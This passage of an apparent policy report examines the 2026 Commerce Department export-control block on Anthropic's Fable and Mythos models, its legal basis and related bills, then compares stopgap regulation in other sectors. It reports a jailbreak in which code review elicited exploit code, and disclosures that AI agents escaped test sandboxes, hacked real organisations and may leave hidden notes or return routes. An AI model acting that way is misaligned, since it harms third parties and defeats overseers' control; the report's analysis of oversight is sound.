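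The exemption of 26 June covered a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that work with the company had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). Fable remained blocked, so Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. This made sense because the government could vet each organisation that used it. Defenders had also missed Mythos, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown had reduced some allies' cyber capabilities.

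To redeploy Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, the company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

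The final letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Commerce has rescinded the order, but Anthropic still has reason to act as though it could be reimposed.

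### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

The government did not publish its evidence. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fortune reported that officials called the controls a last resort and that Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. One official told Axios that rival models were not as dangerous as Mythos. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

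Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had identified several vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

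Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But the tests concern a specific claim that the government could have rebutted with its own results, and it does not appear to have done so. Anthropic also reports that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and thought both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers disagreed with the urgency of its order.

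The government's concern was partly reasonable, because only the safeguards separated the public from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without them. Any successful bypass therefore deserved a quick response. Anthropic accepts that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and an official deciding on a Friday could not know whether a worse technique would follow. This could justify pausing Fable for a few days, but it does not explain the ban on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never opened to the public. Officials' distrust of the growing list of Mythos users explains that ban better than the jailbreak does.

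Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft's four criteria are how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first because older models could do the same. If officials had applied the scale on 12 June, they would have had to test that claim before ordering a shutdown, but the scale would not be binding.

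### Is answering a prompt an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited as legal grounds the rule on foreign military intelligence and the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the export laws unprecedented.

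When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the prompt travels to a data centre, the model runs there, and an answer travels back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control. The choice decides who needs a licence:

| What the government controls | Lawyer in Toronto gets a contract summarised | Hacker abroad gets working attack code | Foreign engineer at Anthropic handles the weights |
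|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Dangerous answers | No licence | Probably a licence | No licence |
| All access | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Controlling the model weights fits the law best, because copying them would transfer the technology itself. The regulations also define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. Lutnick's order needed the broadest reading, because it applied to every foreign user regardless of what they asked. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but thinks a total ban would require proof that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

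Most of the other lawyers are more sceptical. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

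Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the rule that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely being able to access a technology is not enough. Commerce might reply that users can copy a model by distillation, training a new model on its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which programmers can do with effort. The regulations still do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

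The section on emerging technologies poses another difficulty for Commerce. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the secretary may impose controls, including interim ones, on technology after it has been "identified" through a process that involves several agencies and a period for public comment. Commerce could cite its 2018 request for comments on a list of emerging technologies that included AI, but it would still have to show that the process had identified models like Fable. The four members of Congress raised the question of process, and Kessler's answer that such letters need no interagency approval does not settle it.

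The military-intelligence rule has a narrower defect. It covers only particular countries, but the letter applied to every country, including Britain and Canada. The rule began in BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), an interim final rule about a short list of foreign spy agencies, and Commerce used it five years later to restrict a commercial chatbot.

The critics have the better argument about access. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what "export" means without deferring to BIS, and BIS's own earlier opinions support the critics. An order limited to the weights, or to attack code, would have been easier to defend.

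No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and an emergency-powers statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), and asked a judge in Washington to vacate it (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide, though Legion could argue that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose it.

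Anthropic did better by negotiating than it could have done in court, and HSF Kramer draws the same lesson for other companies. A judge struck down the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, calling them "illegal and baseless", but only in late August, months after the dispute began (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). The judge had also said the government's position seemed at odds with the First Amendment. Anthropic might have made that argument against Commerce too, since the exemption for export controls does not rule it out. But Anthropic was losing revenue every day, so a deal in eighteen days was better for it than a ruling after several months.

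### Executive Order 14409

The letter arrived ten days after President Trump chose a voluntary approach to the same risk. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which instructed security agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order also instructed them to create a voluntary framework for reviewing such models before release. Both were due by 1 August.

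The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Because the threshold is secret, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered. A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days and helps choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The 30 days run before release to those partners, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), so the public may wait longer than a month.

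Trump's order also rules out using the framework to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The letter to Anthropic did not formally contradict this, because Lutnick relied on export law, not the order. In practice the letter and the order worked together. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

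On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. The agencies finished the framework in August but have not published it, so nobody outside the process can check how the government picks trusted partners, protects trade secrets or decides that a review is over.

It is also doubtful whether such a review would have prevented the June crisis. Anthropic had already given the government early access, and official and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Amazon found its technique after release, when the order's review would have been over. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps, including developers that decline to take part and reviews too short to find risks.

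### Guidance on agents that escape from tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. These environments, called sandboxes, are meant to keep an AI agent away from outside systems while testers see what it can do. Export letters do little to address this problem because they restrict who may receive a model, and in these cases the developer was the only user.

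In October the government responded with voluntary guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and CAISI, which had by then changed its name to reflect the government's preferred term "super intelligence". Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal advice yet on securing such tests. The agencies' main recommendations were these:

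- **Contain the agent in layers.** Developers should secure the model, the software that runs it, the computer and the network separately, so that one failure does not give an agent access to the internet.
- **Do not rely only on AI to watch AI.** People should test the controls as well, and developers should use monitoring tools from outside the environment.
- **Look for hidden traces.** Agents may leave notes for one another or set up ways to return.
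- **Plan the shutdown.** Companies should have a policy on when to stop a test or take a model offline, and senior executives should decide on pausing and restarting after they hear the risks.
- **Let outsiders check.** Independent auditors should assess the controls and the monitoring.

The second recommendation asks for the biggest change. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor tests because there is too much data for people to read. A company would have to give human reviewers the most important cases and run fewer or slower tests if they could not keep up, because hiring a few more reviewers would not be enough.

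No agency can enforce the guidance, and AI developers, unlike banks, have no federal examiners to press them to follow it. Kessler's threat to limit model releases gives companies a reason to cooperate before a launch, but a dangerous internal test may never lead to a launch.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in what a developer must do before release:

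| Measure | Before release | Power to block | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | None in the order | In effect, framework unpublished |
| "Is informed" letter | No review | Access by foreigners, and in June 2026 everyone's | Available to Commerce now |
| October 2026 guidance | Advice on safe testing | None | Published, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes | Proposed |
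| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval | Yes | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft |

Schiff's MONITOR Act would most clearly make the review binding, because developers of advanced models would need approval and could not decline to take part. The SAFE AI Act would go further in other ways. It would let evaluators inside the company watch the internal tests that the October guidance covers, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Another draft, the Republican-era Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, covers transparency and security testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

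None of the three main proposals appears to limit "is informed" letters. If one of them passed unchanged, Commerce would gain a statutory power to block models and could still block them by letter, with little judicial review. Officials in a hurry would probably still prefer the letter. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen their position by settling, in the government's favour, the argument over whether export law covers remote access. The Senate does not appear to have passed it.

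A limit on the letters would be simple to draft. Congress could require Commerce to give the company its reasons and evidence, let a judge review the order within days, and make the order lapse after a fixed time unless BIS turned it into a rule. European data protection authorities already face a similar time limit of three months when they bypass the lead authority. Under these requirements, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June 2026, but it would have had to give its reasons to Anthropic and, if necessary, to a court.

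Some lawmakers in both parties want clearer rules. The four members who wrote to Lutnick asked whether he would use ordinary rulemaking if he meant to control other models. At Kessler's hearing, the committee's top Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy in private letters to single companies. Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process that applies equally to all developers.

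The June letter may have influenced the bills, since all three would give the department that sent it the power to block models. This is weak evidence that the bills codify the letter, because CAISI was already testing models in that department. Congress would also have to decide which harms justify a block and how a developer can contest one, and the letter to Anthropic contains no answer to either question.

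## Evidence from larger samples and other sectors

Most of the instruments described so far led to a lawsuit, a legislative vote or a public withdrawal. The typical stopgap probably attracts much less attention, so larger samples are a better guide to what usually happens. GAO sampled rules that US agencies issued without prior notice, the law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed people who write or follow guidance, and researchers at Arizona State University catalogued soft law on AI. None measured how often legislatures later turned stopgaps into statutes.

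### What agencies do after skipping the comments

GAO has the most reliable numbers, because agencies publish their binding rules in the Federal Register, which let GAO draw a proper sample. For a December 2012 report, it examined 1,338 final rules that 52 agencies had published between 2003 and 2010. These included every major rule (roughly, one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year) from the last four years of that period, and random samples of the rest. Agencies had skipped the proposal stage for about 35% of major rules, with a margin of error of seven percentage points, and about 44% of the others, with a margin of four.

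Few of these rules responded to a sudden danger. GAO examined 123 of the major ones and found that agencies had claimed good cause for 92, but had cited an emergency for only 19 of those. More often, Congress had set a deadline that left too little time for comments (36 rules) or had already dictated the content (31). About 70% of the 123 involved federal payments, such as disaster aid or health care reimbursements. An emergency rule on a new technology is therefore unusual among them.

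GAO then traced what happened to the 123 rules up to June 2012:

| Stage | Rules |
|---|---|
| Major rules without prior notice | 123 |
| The agency had some choice over the content | 88 |
| It asked for comments after issuing the rule | 77 |
| It published a follow-up rule | 51 |
| The follow-up rule changed the text | 31 |

In the other 26 of the 77 cases, the agency published neither a follow-up rule nor a reply, although people had commented on at least 15 of them. One of these rules, which defined a "pre-existing condition" for the 2010 health care law, drew 4,627 comments.

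Late comments can still be useful, since agencies changed 31 of the 51 rules they revisited, mostly in response to comments. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, dropped two provisions from an interim rule on air cargo screening, which made the rule cheaper to follow.

Agencies left 34% of the rules in this sample unfinished, still in their first version, compared with 55% (64 of 116) in GAO's 2026 report. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this sample covers only rules on which the agency had some choice and had invited comments, while GAO's 2026 count includes 30 rules for the pandemic loan programme. Even if all 30 were unfinished, 34 of the other 86 rules, or about 40%, would be too.

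The White House budget office rejected GAO's 2012 recommendation that it issue guidance encouraging agencies to reply to such comments. It later agreed that agencies should reply but planned no further updates, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

Agencies used 109 different terms for the 554 rules in the sample that had skipped the proposal stage. GAO warned that a law aimed at "interim rules" would miss many rules that work the same way under other names. The 180-day limit in the 2023–2024 bill would have the same weakness if it depended on the label.

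### Parrillo's interviews on guidance

GAO's sample leaves out most guidance, which agencies do not have to publish as rules. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo, who teaches at Yale, tested the complaint that agencies apply guidance rigidly and so pressure firms into treating it as law. The Administrative Conference of the United States commissioned the research, and he interviewed 135 people across eight areas of regulation, including current and former officials, industry lawyers, executives and staff of non-profit groups. In his summary for a Yale Journal on Regulation symposium, he concluded that the complaint often has a basis in fact.

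He thought much of the pressure to follow guidance came from a firm's situation, and that officials' desire to evade rulemaking was not the main cause. A company that needs an agency's approval for a product, or that expects inspectors every year, has good reason to follow the guidance even if nobody insists. Officials also have reasons to refuse exceptions, which take time to justify and can look unfair to competitors who did not get one.

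This matches what happened to banks under the model-risk letter. It also suggests that the Federal Reserve's 2021 ban on criticising "violations" of guidance could remove only part of the pressure.

Interviews can explain why guidance binds, but they cannot show what share of guidance is binding. People with a grievance or a long career in the field may also be more willing to be interviewed. Jotwell's reviewer, writing for the online journal of legal scholarship, thought the method suited the subject because guidance is itself fluid and informal.

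There is less quantitative research on guidance. In *Policies that Bind*, Haeder and Yackee (2020) drew on a study of 41 US Food and Drug Administration policies, 20 made through notice and comment and 21 through guidance. A sample split almost evenly can help to compare the two routes, but not to estimate how common each is. They concluded that the field needs more quantitative research.

### 634 programmes on AI

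The Arizona State database is the largest of these collections. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant looked for every use of soft law to govern AI, whatever the issue, institution or jurisdiction, according to Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021). They found 634 programmes from 64 countries and regions and, according to ASU Law, classified them by up to 107 variables and themes. The programmes date from 2001 to 2019, and Tech Monitor reports that about 90% of them, or roughly 570, appeared between 2017 and 2019.

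The database is a weaker guide to regulators' stopgaps than its size suggests because it also includes the work of private bodies, such as professional societies' codes of ethics and private certification schemes. Other researchers who counted AI ethics documents with different criteria got very different totals. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) mentions catalogues of more than 150, about 80 and 36 documents.

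The cut-off date matters even more, because the collection ends before the EU's AI Act, ChatGPT and nearly all the AI measures in the preceding chapters. It describes what each programme contained and who ran it, but not what became of it after 2019, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate of codification. Somebody could now calculate one by checking which of the 634 texts have lapsed, been revised or left wording in a statute. Gutierrez and Marchant had a different purpose for the collection. In *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they hoped that the findings would suggest ways to make soft law more effective and credible.

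### Emergency directives for pipelines and railways

An expiry date is a common remedy for entrenchment, and the American pipeline directives show how much it can achieve. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline shut 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline for a week. Until then the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had only offered pipeline operators voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the TSA did not track which operators adopted them.

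TSA then used an emergency power to issue binding directives. It told critical pipeline operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, assess their weaknesses and adopt specific defences. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* records that the directive on defences took effect on 26 July 2021 and was due to expire a year later. The Record reported that operators objected that it was too rigid, and TSA revised it to give them more flexibility. TSA also issued directives to railways, including one on defences in October 2022.

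Under the statute, an emergency directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board, which has members from seven departments and security bodies, ratifies it. A ratified directive can last up to a year. TSA has kept renewing the directives, and the Board has kept ratifying them. By June 2026, TSA had issued more than twenty cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways.

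Each time, TSA has said it intends to replace the directives with a permanent rule. TSA (2024) proposed one in November 2024, and the comment period closed in February 2025. The rule would cover 293 operators: 115 pipeline systems, 73 freight railways, 34 passenger railways and transit agencies, and 71 bus companies. It would cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. TSA had not finalised the rule by June 2026 and does not appear to have done so since. The Congressional Research Service thinks President Trump's orders to cut regulatory burdens could delay it further.

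Two railway subsidiaries of Canada's CN challenged the rail directives. They argued that an emergency is a definite, unforeseen event, so a threat that lasts for years cannot be one. Railway associations supported the challenge. According to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*, the associations complained that repeated emergency renewals kept them out of the rulemaking process.

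The railways lost in August 2025, when the Seventh Circuit decided *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*. The court conceded that CN's view had "intuitive appeal" but relied on the statute, under which TSA must skip notice and comment whenever its administrator determines that a directive must be issued immediately. It noted that TSA had used fresh intelligence for each renewal and that presidents have kept some national emergencies in force for decades, including one over Iran declared in 1979. *Loper Bright* did not help the railways much, because it still allows Congress to leave a judgement to an agency by statute.

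CN also argued that TSA should have weighed the costs, which TSA had estimated at about $100 million a year for freight railways under the proposed rule. The court replied that the statute requires this for a "regulation" but does not mention a "security directive". TSA therefore has a reason to keep using directives, since it would have to weigh costs before issuing a permanent rule. The judges assumed that a permanent rule was near because the comment period had closed, but TSA had not issued one ten months later.

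TSA proposed cybersecurity requirements for large airports in August 2022, received hundreds of comments and withdrew the proposal in November. In March 2023 it imposed largely the same requirements as an emergency measure. The board that runs Spokane's airport sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit in January 2026. The court held in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026) that TSA's power over aviation security extends to cyberattacks. It refused to consider Spokane's argument that the Oversight Board had never ratified the measure, because nobody had raised it with TSA first. A company that objects to an emergency order under this statute has to raise every objection with the agency before it goes to court.

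Judges have been stricter where TSA did not claim an emergency. In *City of Billings v. TSA*, decided the same month as the railway case, the D.C. Circuit (2025) reviewed a rule addressing the risk that airport workers might smuggle weapons on board. TSA had proposed the rule in 2020 and taken nearly three years to finish it, but had let only airport operators comment. The court held that TSA should have let the general public comment too, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

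The rail and pipeline directives are a borderline case of entrenchment. TSA has made a new finding of urgency each year and revised the text, and the threat from foreign hackers remains. But the officials who ratify the directives all work in the executive branch and have no obvious reason to refuse. The expiry date required them to review the directives every year but did not make TSA finish the rule.

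The Coast Guard, part of the same department as TSA, did finish a binding rule. It first gave ports and shipping companies guidance on including cybersecurity in their security plans, then published the rule in January 2025, effective that July. The Coast Guard may have finished a rule when TSA did not because its guidance could not compel anyone, whereas TSA already had most of what it wanted from its directives. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the cybersecurity agency CISA had no stopgap and still missed the October 2025 deadline for a rule on reporting cyber incidents, which Congress had ordered in 2022.

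### A security framework and a privacy bill of rights

Two voluntary texts from the Obama administration show how much the outcomes of soft law can vary. In 2012 a bill on critical infrastructure cybersecurity failed in the Senate. In February 2013 President Obama instead ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory and standards body with little regulatory power, to write a voluntary framework with industry.

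NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014. It sorted security work into five functions: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. An organisation compares its current practice with a target it chooses, then works on the gaps. Congress endorsed the approach that December in a law that told NIST to keep supporting voluntary standards. In May 2017 President Trump made the framework compulsory for federal agencies by executive order. NIST published a second version in February 2024, which added governance as a sixth function.

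The framework has since moved closer to binding private companies. TSA's proposed rule would require higher-risk pipeline and rail operators to compare their security each year with a target profile based on the framework. The Coast Guard only encouraged its use.

The White House published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in February 2012. Its seven principles included individual control over personal data, transparency and limits on collection. Officials planned to bring companies and consumer groups together to write codes of conduct, which the Federal Trade Commission could enforce against companies that had promised to follow them. The administration also asked Congress to put the principles into law.

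The talks produced a code on privacy notices for mobile apps in 2013. In 2015, consumer groups walked out of talks on facial recognition because they could not get industry to accept a basic rule on consent. The White House published a draft bill in February 2015, but companies thought it too burdensome and privacy advocates thought it too weak, and it never became law.

Both texts had a president's backing and grew out of talks with industry, so those factors don't explain the difference. The security framework asked companies to do something largely in their own interest and let them choose how far to go. The president could also impose it on federal agencies without Congress. The privacy principles would have limited how companies earned money from data, and no president could give consumers legal rights by executive order. The FCC's net neutrality principles met similar resistance from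 the companies they would have restrained.

### China's Interim Measures

China took a third course by making its interim rules binding from the start. On 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI for comment. That July, it and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August.

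The consultation softened the text considerably. The draft would have required training data and generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of language models could guarantee, while the final version asked for effective steps to improve accuracy. The final version also exempted companies and researchers that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and replaced the draft's schedule of fines with penalties under existing laws.

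Providers must label certain generated content, use lawfully obtained training data and exclude content the authorities forbid, including incitement to subvert state power. Services able to influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with the regulator.

The measures have no expiry date and were still in force at the start of 2026. By then, regulators had added a national standard on the security of generative AI and separate rules on labelling, both in effect since autumn 2025. China's cabinet listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Lawmakers instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding a general article on AI that took effect in January 2026. The amendment codifies the measures only loosely, since the detailed duties remain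 in the measures themselves.

"Interim" is a poor guide to how long a Chinese rule will last. China's interim regulations on value-added tax took effect in 1994, and a statute replaced them only in 2026. Companies in China also cannot challenge a ministry's rules in court the way American companies do, because Chinese courts cannot annul those rules.

### Whether soft law is the only tool fast enough

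Marchant argues for soft law because technology develops faster than legislation, a gap known as the "pacing problem". In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he expects soft law to fill the gap in AI governance, at least in the short term, but accepts that weak enforcement makes it inherently imperfect. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he uses stem-cell research to show that soft law can still influence behavior. The top journals publish only scientists who show that they have followed agreed standards, which he says has proved a strong incentive.

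Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation of new technology, has argued that soft law was already becoming the normal way to govern such technology in the United States. He values soft law for its speed and for the flexibility it leaves to innovators.

Some critics think soft law gives officials too much power. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* (2024), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, objects that agencies use guidance to bind people without adequate notice or public input. Other critics think soft law asks too little of companies and lets legislators put off harder decisions. The law professor Ryan Calo called a 2021 essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law*, a fair description of a field that produced some 570 sets of principles and programmes in three years.

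Binding rules can also be issued quickly, so the evidence does not support the claim that soft law is the only tool fast enough. TSA issued its first binding pipeline directive in the same month as the Colonial attack. China went from draft to binding rules in four months, including a consultation. American agencies skipped the proposal stage for a third of their major rules. In each case, a statute or the political system had already given the regulator the power to act. Where no such power exists, as with most safety questions about frontier models in the United States, Marchant is right that soft law is often all a government can produce quickly. President Trump chose soft law for pre-release reviews in Executive Order 14409.

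The objection about scrutiny has better support. Parrillo's interviews suggest that many firms cannot treat guidance as optional. GAO found that agencies that revisited a rule changed it 61% of the time, which suggests what firms lose when nobody consults them. But the objection applies to emergency measures as much as to soft law. The railways had no say over binding directives, while NIST wrote a voluntary framework in open workshops with the companies that would use it.

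The claim that soft law lets legislators wait is the hardest to test, because it depends on what they would have done without it. The comparisons here give it little support. The Senate rejected a cybersecurity bill before NIST's framework existed. Congress passed its law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, while the pipeline directives were in force. On privacy, the White House was asking Congress to act, and the disagreement between companies and advocates was enough to stop a bill. Soft law may make delay more comfortable, but in these cases legislators had other reasons for it.

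### Stopgaps that leave no record

All of this evidence suffers from selection bias, because some outcomes are much easier to find than others. Suppose regulators issue 100 stopgaps, of which legislators turn 20 into statutes and let 80 lapse. Committee papers and law firms' newsletters record all 20 codified stopgaps, but a researcher can trace only 20 of the lapsed ones, because regulators took the rest off their websites and nobody had sued over them. The researcher therefore finds 40 stopgaps and reports a codification rate of 50%, when the true rate is 20%.

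Missing records are a practical problem for American guidance. Sutherland Institute's *Federal agency ‘guidance’ uses a backdoor approach to avoid open public process*, which is also critical of guidance, points out that nobody collects guidance comprehensively. It cites estimates that an agency's guidance can run to twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations. An October 2019 executive order told agencies to put their guidance in searchable databases, and 32 departments and agencies wrote procedures for issuing it. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Some instruments, such as most of Commerce's "is informed" letters, never become public.

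The same bias affects the nine cases in finance, data protection, telecoms and frontier AI. They were included because their outcomes are known, which favours contested instruments. The comparators in this chapter are also famous examples. Challenges are therefore almost certainly rarer than the cases suggest, and codification probably is too. The direction of the bias is less clear for entrenchment, because it is easy to miss both stopgaps that lapsed after a few months and those that firms have followed for twenty years without complaint.

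GAO avoided most of this problem by starting from a complete list of rules and then checking what had happened to each. Researchers could do the same for AI by listing every guideline, letter and order that regulators issued in 2026, including the dull ones, and checking on each one in five years. The list would have to include copies of the texts, since some of the originals will have disappeared by then.
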